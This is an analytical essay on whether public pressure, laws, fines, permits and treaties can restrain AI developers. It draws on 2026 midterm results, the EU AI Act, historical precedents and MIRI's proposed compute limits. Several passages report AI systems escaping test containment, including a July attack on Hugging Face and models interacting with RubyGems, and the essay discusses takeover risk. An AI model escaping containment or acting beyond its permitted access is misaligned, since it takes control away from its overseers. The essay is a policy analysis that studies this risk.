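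If public opinion can move officials on nuclear war, it can probably move them on AI. But the experiment compared public support of roughly 19% with support of 81%, and that 62-point difference moved the parliamentarians by 16 points. If the effect were proportional, a 10-point rise in public support would move them by about 2.6 points. The participants also faced no lobbyists, donors or party leaders, and most were ordinary government employees recruited online, not people who advise presidents.

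Government employees in both countries also thought their own leader was more likely to order a strike on Iran when the public favoured it. An official who isn't swayed by polls herself may therefore still act on them, by preparing for what she expects her colleagues to do.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is the closest historical parallel to a mass campaign against superintelligence. It had a simple demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for nuclear disarmament in New York's Central Park. That year the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. In polls, around 70% of Americans supported it.

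On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. No AI campaigner has had an audience that large. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast, and *Before and After The Day After* (William Adams and colleagues, 1986) reports the unexpected result that views on nuclear policy barely changed. A 1985 study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change their position on defence.

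The most likely explanation is that most viewers already feared nuclear war and supported the freeze, so few were left to convince. Weeks of publicity had also prepared viewers for what they would see. If this explanation is right, the surveys show the limits of a film shown late in a campaign, and a film about a less familiar danger might change more minds.

At first, policy moved in the opposite direction. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the first arrived the next day. The House of Representatives had passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the freeze in October. A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most voters also supported the freeze but based their votes on other issues.

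Yet American policy did soften. In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. Admirers of *The Day After* often cite his diary entry from October 1983, when he watched the film at Camp David and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But in the same entry he concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent, which he had believed all along. He had also already told the nation in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

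Historians can name at least three causes besides protest. Reagan was shaken to learn that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted an agreement. Some conservatives credit Reagan's military build-up with forcing the Soviets to negotiate. However, Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring a reluctant administration to arms talks. The timing fits, since Reagan proposed new talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as the freeze campaign was growing quickly.

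The nuclear freeze movement probably influenced when Reagan negotiated and how he spoke, but it did not get the freeze. This is a weaker success than Wilson's case for a mass movement suggests. Besides the memory of Hiroshima, freeze campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Governments owned all the weapons, and no company could expect to make a fortune by building more of them for the public.

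### What the AI industry bought

In 2026 AI became an election issue for the first time. The American midterms on 3 November tested whether voters would punish politicians who favoured light regulation and whether developers' money could protect them.

The money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, which shares its name with the London pollster, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic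 gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that none of the money went on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the count Stan cites. Most of it went to party primaries, where Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on one candidate.

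That man was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry can defeat a politician who regulates it. Outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. Leading the Future may have kept an opponent out of office, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an ally of the industry instead.

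Money spent attacking candidates can still work by frightening politicians who are never attacked. Sledge describes the strategy as a copy of the one used by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish some candidates and reward others. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and election results would not show that decision.

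The industry mostly stayed out of contested general-election races, which had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending when Sledge wrote, five days before the vote. In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, though the landslide against their party would have defeated many of them anyway.

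The networks' advertisements, which are more revealing than their results, largely avoided mentioning AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). This fits Culpepper's argument, at least in the case of Leading the Future, since an industry that does best when few people are watching has no reason to raise the subject.

Guardrails Alliance, a group that favours regulation, took the opposite approach and tried to make AI policy itself an election issue. It ran advertisements in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California attacking candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency for AI. The fourth premise depends on candidates like him. But El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability, so even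 his supporters may not have been voting on the risk of extinction.

### The 56% and what they were voting about

In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. This was the most quoted number of the election, and it looks like a very large change from June, when only 6% of voters named AI among their two top issues.

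The result for AI is much less surprising beside the other answers, because AI came well behind the top concerns. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Like Pew's, this was a rating question.

It isn't even clear that the 56% were talking about AI. Lundry says the question was about "AI and data centers", but Nazzaro and Frazin say the same result was about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. According to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, one firm, SSRS, ran the exit polls for a consortium that included the main television networks, so these are probably all the same answers. The networks'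 matching figures therefore don't count as independent confirmation of one another.

An experiment from the week before the election shows how much question wording can inflate such a number. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them in half at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half the same question only if they first said those positions had influenced them at all. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". In the same survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which put the issue 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that can't explain the 24-point gap between two random halves of one sample.

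An issue that ranks 14th can still decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". The race would have been tied if about one voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted, so data centres could have decided it by moving that many voters to Brown, although no poll shows that they did.

#### Votes against data centres

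The clearest votes were local. By Lundry's count, 47 measures on data centres were on ballots in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives a similarly one-sided tally of 40 out of 41, though it differs in what it counts. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

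Support was highest for restrictions on things people could picture. Restrictions averaged 81% of the vote when advisory votes simply asked whether residents wanted data centres, and 79% when the vote was on a particular project. Rules about procedure that did not mention data centres averaged 51%. This is a bad sign for campaigners who mainly demand procedures, such as audits and incident reports.

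These ballot results changed policy directly, which hardly anything else covered here has done. But only about 260,000 people voted in the 47 contests combined, compared with roughly 112 million in the 2022 midterms. In most of these places, the question was also on the ballot because residents were already angry.

When TrueDot.ai asked voters what concerned them most about data centres, more said higher electricity bills (23%) than harms from AI (15%). In a separate August survey of 1,000 adults, which let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). So perhaps one opponent in seven was mainly concerned about AI itself, and some of those were surely thinking of jobs rather than extinction. None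 of the exit-poll figures separates out voters who feared extinction.

CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This connection doesn't necessarily mean that either view causes the other.

#### The national swing

The Democrats' victory was the largest of its kind since 1974, and it had obvious causes unrelated to AI. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a Navigator Research survey of 3,000 midterm voters, found that inflation and the cost of living motivated more of them than anything else. In another large survey, 60% of voters disapproved of Trump and 81% of those voted for Democrats, so about 49% of all voters did both (News India Times, *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*). CBS News (2026) called the election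 "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the exit polls make that very hard to believe. The August survey makes a more careful case. It found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean that the issue won Democrats some votes, or that Democratic voters took up a position their candidates had begun to advertise.

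The election does show that politicians can campaign against the AI industry and win. Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas after promising to halt approvals for new data centres and mocking his own pause as one "in name only". Politicians of both parties will remember her win, and this may affect policy more than the number of votes the issue actually changed.

### The laws so far

What governments have actually done falls well short of what most Americans tell pollsters they want.

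| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and may not punish whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's therapy law | Forbids AI from providing psychotherapy | In force since August 2025 |
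| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
| Sanders's bill | Would ban superintelligence | Introduced in September 2026 |

The first two laws deal with catastrophic risks and could produce useful warnings, but neither limits how capable a system developers may build. Both are also weaker than the bills legislators first passed. SB 53 leaves out a requirement in its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047, that developers be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut these to $1 million and $3 million before she signed it in December 2025. That is roughly what Culpepper would predict for the months after a vote, when the public pays less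 attention.

The timing of two state AI laws is some evidence against the fourth premise. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, when only 7% of Americans counted AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress. A few committed legislators and their expert advisers seem to have passed these laws with very little help from public attention to the issue. Public concern may still have mattered by making it politically safe to vote for the bills.

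The White House accord came after AI had become a more prominent public issue, so it is a better test of what public alarm can get from a reluctant government. In mid-September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September, five weeks before the election, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

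That month's alarm probably pushed him to act, and he chose a step that demanded very little of him. An anxious voter who saw the ceremony on television could easily have believed that the government had taken charge. AI's popularity among Republicans rose sharply around then, which fits the idea that a gesture can satisfy some of the demand for a law.

Sanders's bill goes much further, but unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

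### After the election

The winners of November's races don't take office until January, so they can't yet have voted to change any law. Trump's first moves don't suggest he thinks voters told him to slow AI down. On election night he promised to use his veto to force Democrats to compromise. Within days he was threatening to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, Talking Points Memo reports. If he vetoed a federal AI law, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so even a very large Democratic majority would probably need Republican votes.

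The states can move sooner. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on building data centres in Texas, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the American capacity due to come online by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal. Voters who were thinking about their electricity bills might therefore slow AI development by accident. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that capacity doubles every year (an invented figure) and that Texas's quarter is never built anywhere else. Developers would reach any given capacity later by

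log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.42 years

or about five months. But the real delay would be shorter, because a halt to new approvals may not stop projects already under way and companies can move others to friendlier states. It would also end whenever they had caught up, with no rule in place about what they could build next.

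## Whether outside pressure can change developers' incentives

Governments can lift limits on AI development as quickly as they impose them. Governor Abbott lost the Texas election on 3 November. By 16 November the state's environmental regulator was again issuing the data-centre permits he had told it to withhold, as Mesa reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). It soon issued one to Elon Musk's SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause had delayed companies but had not made them less eager to build.

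The fifth premise of the argument for public awareness is that limits will constrain developers and lower the risk. A limit can stop developers from doing something they would still benefit from, or it can change their incentives so that they would no longer benefit from it.

In the earlier made-up example, skipping three months of safety tests left a developer 14 units better off. A regulator could override that incentive by keeping the model off the market until the developer finished the tests. Or it could change the incentive by charging 20 units for skipping them, which would leave the developer 6 units worse off.

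A rule that overrides the developer's incentive works while someone enforces it, but the developer would still gain by spending up to 14 units on lawyers, lobbyists or a site abroad to get round it. If the incentive itself has changed, the developer has no reason to look for a way round. But a charge of 10 units would not change the incentive, and neither would a charge of 20 that the government rarely collected.

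### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines than the American state laws on catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

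In September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was about $70 billion. The report relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With those figures, the largest possible fine would be:

0.03 × $70 billion = $2.1 billion

$2.1 billion / $1.4 trillion = 0.15%

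Even if the Commission were certain to impose the maximum fine, OpenAI would gain overall from any breach that raised its value by 0.2%, or $2.8 billion.

A real fine would probably be smaller. The law uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so a company whose sales had tripled since then would pay at most 1% of its current turnover. The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, hear the company's defence and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

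The chance *p* also depends on several steps, each of which could fail. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the Commission discovers a breach, a 50% chance that it then acts, and a 70% chance that the fine survives in court (all invented numbers). Multiplying these gives a *p* of only 0.21, which lowers the expected fine to $0.44 billion, or 0.03% of OpenAI's reported valuation.

American state fines are tiny by comparison. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 23 minutes at its reported revenue rate.

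Fines may still deter developers more than this arithmetic suggests. Most companies obey most laws without calculating whether obeying is profitable, and an official finding against a developer could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. But developers in a race have more reason than most companies to do the calculation.

### Keeping a model off the European market

The European Commission may also request under *Article 93* that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which could cost the developer much more than a fine. If a fifth of OpenAI's sales were in Europe (an invented share), losing them would cost about $14 billion a year, so eight weeks off the European market would cost as much as the largest possible fine. The losses would continue until the developer complied, whereas a company can pay a fine without changing what it does.

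The penalty for refusing a Commission request to withdraw a model is the same fine of up to 3%, so a developer could in theory pay it and keep selling. But few European banks or ministries would want to buy a model that the Commission had publicly asked its maker to withdraw.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described a more likely way for developers to escape outside pressure in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, by the journalist Joana Soares (2026; not the Soares who runs MIRI). They could say they had fixed the problem, or shut down one model and offer another.

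Withdrawing a model from sale also leaves the developer free to use it internally, such as to help build its successor. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test rather than a product, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models at that stage. Some argue that the Act's research exemption includes testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission says that a developer's duties begin with the first large training run. Its spokesman added that the Commission can enforce them during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, think the current rules do not apply to testing.

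For existential risk, this dispute matters more than the size of the fine, because a system capable of escaping human control might do so before it goes on sale.

The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, and so far it has mostly asked questions. On 6 November it again asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Joana Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that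 distributes software.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has about 125 staff. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. That is a reason to keep *p* low in the calculation above, although the EU has fined American technology companies billions of dollars under other laws.

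### Six levers and how to escape them

Governments are not the only outsiders who can put pressure on a developer.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can cost a developer | How a developer can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and licensing | Governments | Fines, or the right to train or sell a model | Move abroad or work in secret |
| Liability and insurance | Victims, courts and insurers | Damages and premiums | Dispute who caused the harm, or go bankrupt |
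| Data-centre permits | State and local officials | Months of delay | Build elsewhere or generate its own power |
| Customers | Households and businesses | Lost sales | Keep risky work out of its products |
| Investors | Funds and lenders | More expensive capital | Find less cautious investors |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Lost skill and time | Hire replacements or automate the work |

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new laws in California and New York require a developer to get a licence before it trains a model. Licensing would largely avoid the problem of catching offenders. A drug company can't sell a medicine until regulators approve it, so the company has to produce the evidence, and regulators can refuse if they are unsure. Requiring a licence would put AI developers in the same position, although someone would still have to know what counts as evidence of safety.

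#### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to others, which is the most direct way to correct an externality. It cannot do this for human extinction, because no court would remain to award damages.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. Suppose a reckless practice has a 1% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 1 unit. If courts charged an extra 100 units for each small accident, the developer would also pay 1 unit on average. These damages would be due after the small accident, when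 people are still alive to collect them.

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay even earlier, because premiums are due before anything goes wrong. But Weil's proposal would fail if the first serious accident were the fatal one, and insurers have no past cases of superintelligence on which to base a premium. The EU has also shelved plans for liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

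#### Permits for data centres

Developers can't train large models without data centres, which are hard to hide. Permits therefore look like a strong way to put pressure on developers, and Texas tried using them on a large scale. On 3 August Governor Abbott halted new data-centre connections to the state's electricity grid until officials had audited the projects. In September he extended the halt to environmental permits.

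By then companies had asked to connect projects that would use 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. But the state's chief utility regulator, quoted by Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, said a lot of this demand was never going to arrive. A pause on hundreds of gigawatts of requests is therefore much less drastic than it sounds.

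Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites figures from the research firm Modo Energy showing about 25 gigawatts of projects under construction in Texas, another 4.6 with permits, and 90 only announced or in grid studies. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa doesn't think her promised moratorium can stop projects that already have approval. If she is right, nearly 30 gigawatts could go ahead anyway. Companies can also avoid a halt on grid connections by generating their own electricity, as Chevron plans to do for Microsoft.

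Investors still took the threat seriously. In the days after the election, shares in Oracle fell 9%, SpaceX 12.5% and CoreWeave, which builds data centres, almost 19%. Some of the fall may have been a reaction to the Democrats' wider victory, but Texas was an obvious reason to sell shares in these companies in particular.

Texas's environmental regulator resumed issuing permits for data centers before the public had seen the grid operator's audit. The operator was not due to report its full findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Governor Abbott had tied the pause to the audit, but his office told the regulator that the operator had gathered enough information about effects on local communities. An executive order like this is a weak restraint because one politician can lift it with a letter.

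A law would last longer than a pause. Charles Perry, a Texas state senator, has proposed one, backed by a majority of the state Senate, that would cover cooling, water reporting, grid connections and local tax breaks. Ending a tax break would change developers' incentives, which a pause only overrides. But Perry's rules would mostly encourage developers to reduce the burden their data centres place on nearby communities, and a developer that paid its full electricity and water bills could still train any model it liked.

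#### Customers

John Sherman's plan to make unsafe AI bad for business depends on customers leaving. If each subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, OpenAI would have to lose about 8.75 million subscribers for a year to lose as much as the maximum European fine. That would be a huge boycott, though a few hundred large companies cancelling their contracts might have a similar effect.

A boycott changes a developer's incentives only if customers would come back once the developer behaved better, so organisers need a demand that the developer can meet. Customers also mostly see products, so they can tell when a chatbot gives their child terrible advice, but not whether its maker is running a badly contained experiment. A customer who switches to a less careful rival makes the problem slightly worse.

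#### Investors

An investor who owns shares in only one developer usually wants it to go faster, but a pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy should be more cautious. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a developer and 1% of all other companies, which are together worth $100 trillion, and the developer could add $10 billion to its value by taking a 0.1% risk of destroying all the others. The fund's share of the gain would be $100 million, but its share of the expected loss would be $1 billion.

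Large funds have a financial reason to restrain developers even if their managers care only about returns. But their power to do so is limited, because developers can raise money elsewhere and founders often keep voting control. Fund managers may also worry more about this year's performance than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

#### Staff

Developers can replace money more easily than staff, which gives employees some leverage. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and a few of them resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

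OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, but they used it to get the company's chief executive reinstated. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees owned shares and were waiting to sell some, and people whose savings depend on a developer's valuation have a strong reason not to slow the developer down.

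In 2026 more than 1,100 employees, a large number for such a small profession, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". But signatures put no pressure on a developer unless its leaders fear what the signatories will do next. A promise to stop work on a particular training run would be a more serious threat, though it would lose force if AI systems took over more of the research.

### Five doubts about binding developers

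Someone who expects the public to demand strict limits on AI developers might still doubt that such limits can work. Suppose the first company to build a controllable superintelligence would gain $10 trillion. If skipping safety work raised a company's chance of being first by just 1 percentage point, skipping it would be worth an expected $100 billion. With a 50% chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than $200 billion would deter the company, which is nearly three times OpenAI's reported annual revenue. A court is unlikely to impose a fine that large, and the company probably couldn't pay it.

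This is a strong argument against relying on fines, but it doesn't rule out overriding the incentive in other ways. A developer that can't get chips or electricity can't build the system, however much it wants to. Governments can also punish executives personally, since prison doesn't become less frightening as a company gets richer. And a government might reduce the gain itself by refusing to let the winner keep the prize.

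Developers might respond to strict rules by moving abroad or hiding their most dangerous work. Moving is possible because a trained model is only a large file, and many countries would welcome the investment. Secrecy may be a bigger problem, because a developer could keep its best model for internal use and sell the public a weaker one.

Frontier training is hard to hide because it needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and enough electricity to supply a city. Governments that track both would have a good chance of noticing a new site. To learn what happens inside a company, they would have to rely on inspectors and insiders. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to a model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,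 the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Tracking chips will work less well if researchers learn to train dangerous systems with fewer of them.

Rivals in other countries could also catch up while law-abiding developers wait. This worries Amodei and many politicians, and it is the objection most likely to defeat a national law. If America stopped for two years while China continued, the Chinese government might build the same superintelligence slightly later than America would have.

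Some limits also restrain foreign competitors. A rule about what companies may sell in Europe applies equally to American and Chinese developers, and countries that control advanced chips can slow their rivals by refusing to export them. But a long halt would need an agreement that each side could verify. A government might sign one if it believed that superintelligence would kill its own people too, or if it feared losing the race, but it might refuse if it expected to win safely.

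Another worry is that developers will write the rules themselves. Culpepper's work suggests this is most likely after voters stop paying attention. Developers have an incentive to propose requirements that they already meet and smaller competitors don't.

Campaigners can protect themselves somewhat by asking for simple rules, because a limit on the size of a training run is harder to weaken unnoticed than a duty to have "appropriate" safeguards. Companies sometimes support strict rules because they expect to profit from them, so industry involvement is not always a bad sign.

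Regulators also know much less than developers do, as Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press shows. Better pay and more staff would help, but no office of 125 people could keep up with several of the world's richest companies by itself. Licensing would reduce this disadvantage by making developers show that their systems are safe, but it would not help where developers lack the knowledge too.

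### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The best precedent for regulating an industry worldwide is the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many American consumers stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the US government banned most of them in 1978.

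DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, opposed wider limits on them. It had begun research on substitutes but largely gave it up around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as new limits became likely again, and began to support an international agreement. Outside pressure therefore gave the company a commercial reason to invest in a safer technology, which is what campaigners hope it will do for AI.

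Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it from a partial cut in CFCs to a near-total ban, and every country eventually joined. The protocol deals with several of the doubts about limits on AI. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, which made substitutes more attractive before the ban took full effect.

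Some manufacturers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Monitoring worked because CFCs mix into the air, where anybody can measure them. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and taking six years to detect one could be fatal.

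CFCs were easier to limit than AI, mainly because companies found substitutes and nobody expected to gain control of the world by making more CFCs. DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell cooling chemicals, but a company that gives up superintelligence has no harmless product that would bring the same rewards. In some respects, though, AI should be easier to limit, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, while CFCs were in hundreds of millions of fridges, cars and spray cans.

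DuPont's support also had a drawback, because some of the substitutes that chemical companies sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had to negotiate another agreement in 2016 to reduce them.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European consumers limited genetically modified (GM) crops with much less help from the industry. American GM soya began arriving in 1996. Trust in food regulators was already very low, because the British government had admitted that year that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. British supermarkets, including Iceland, Sainsbury's and Tesco, soon removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004.

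The supermarkets removed GM ingredients because keeping them risked losing customers for no benefit. Shoppers gained almost nothing from the ingredients and could buy the same food without them. This also changed the incentive for farmers and seed companies, because a legal crop is worth little if nobody will buy it. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business from Germany to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe the following year.

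AI developers are in a stronger position than producers of genetically modified food were. Many of their users would miss AI, so boycotting it would be harder than choosing a different tin of tomatoes. Developers also don't rely on a small group of shops to reach their customers. AI campaigners have one advantage, which is that large training runs need rare equipment, whereas seeds are cheap to copy and plant.

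Public pressure can also succeed whether or not the danger is real. Scientific academies have generally found approved GM foods to be as safe as other food, so the European campaign against them is good evidence that pressure can restrain an industry, but not that campaigners choose the right targets.

Europe's limits did not stop farmers elsewhere from planting GM crops, which now cover about 200 million hectares worldwide, and Europe itself imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. This hardly mattered to Europeans who wanted to keep GM crops out of local fields, because maize growing in Iowa could not hurt them. But a European ban on superintelligence would not protect Europeans from one that a company built in Texas.

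## What remains unsolved without technical work

If the campaign won a worldwide ban that stopped every company from building superintelligence, nobody would die in a superintelligence's takeover while the ban held. But developers would still not know how to align such a system, so whoever built one after the ban ended would run the same risk. The fifth premise requires limits that lower the risk as well as bind developers, but limits could bind developers for decades and still only postpone the risk.

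Postponing disaster is valuable in itself, because thirty more years of life for eight billion people would be a great benefit. Whether a halt to AI development does more than postpone disaster depends on what researchers learn during it.

### The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website and warned that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. Staff at MIRI explain the plan in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition, govern it together at first, and press other countries to join.

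The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out during it:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

It would also forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ operations on post-training (further training of an existing model), according to MIRI's *Summary*. Under these limits, nobody could train an equal of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the same way again, because it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models that were safe.

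Governments would check all this mainly by tracking chips. They would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. Cheating on small runs would therefore be easy, and the plan relies on small runs being harmless.

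Permitted training runs might not stay harmless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After ten years at that rate, a run at the upper limit could achieve what now takes about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as many operations. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would interview researchers, and perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the necessary skills. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, attempts to disrupt their projects.

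A ban on research is hard to define, because some alignment work also makes AI more capable. For example, researchers developed a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, largely to make the models follow instructions, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. In a talk about the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

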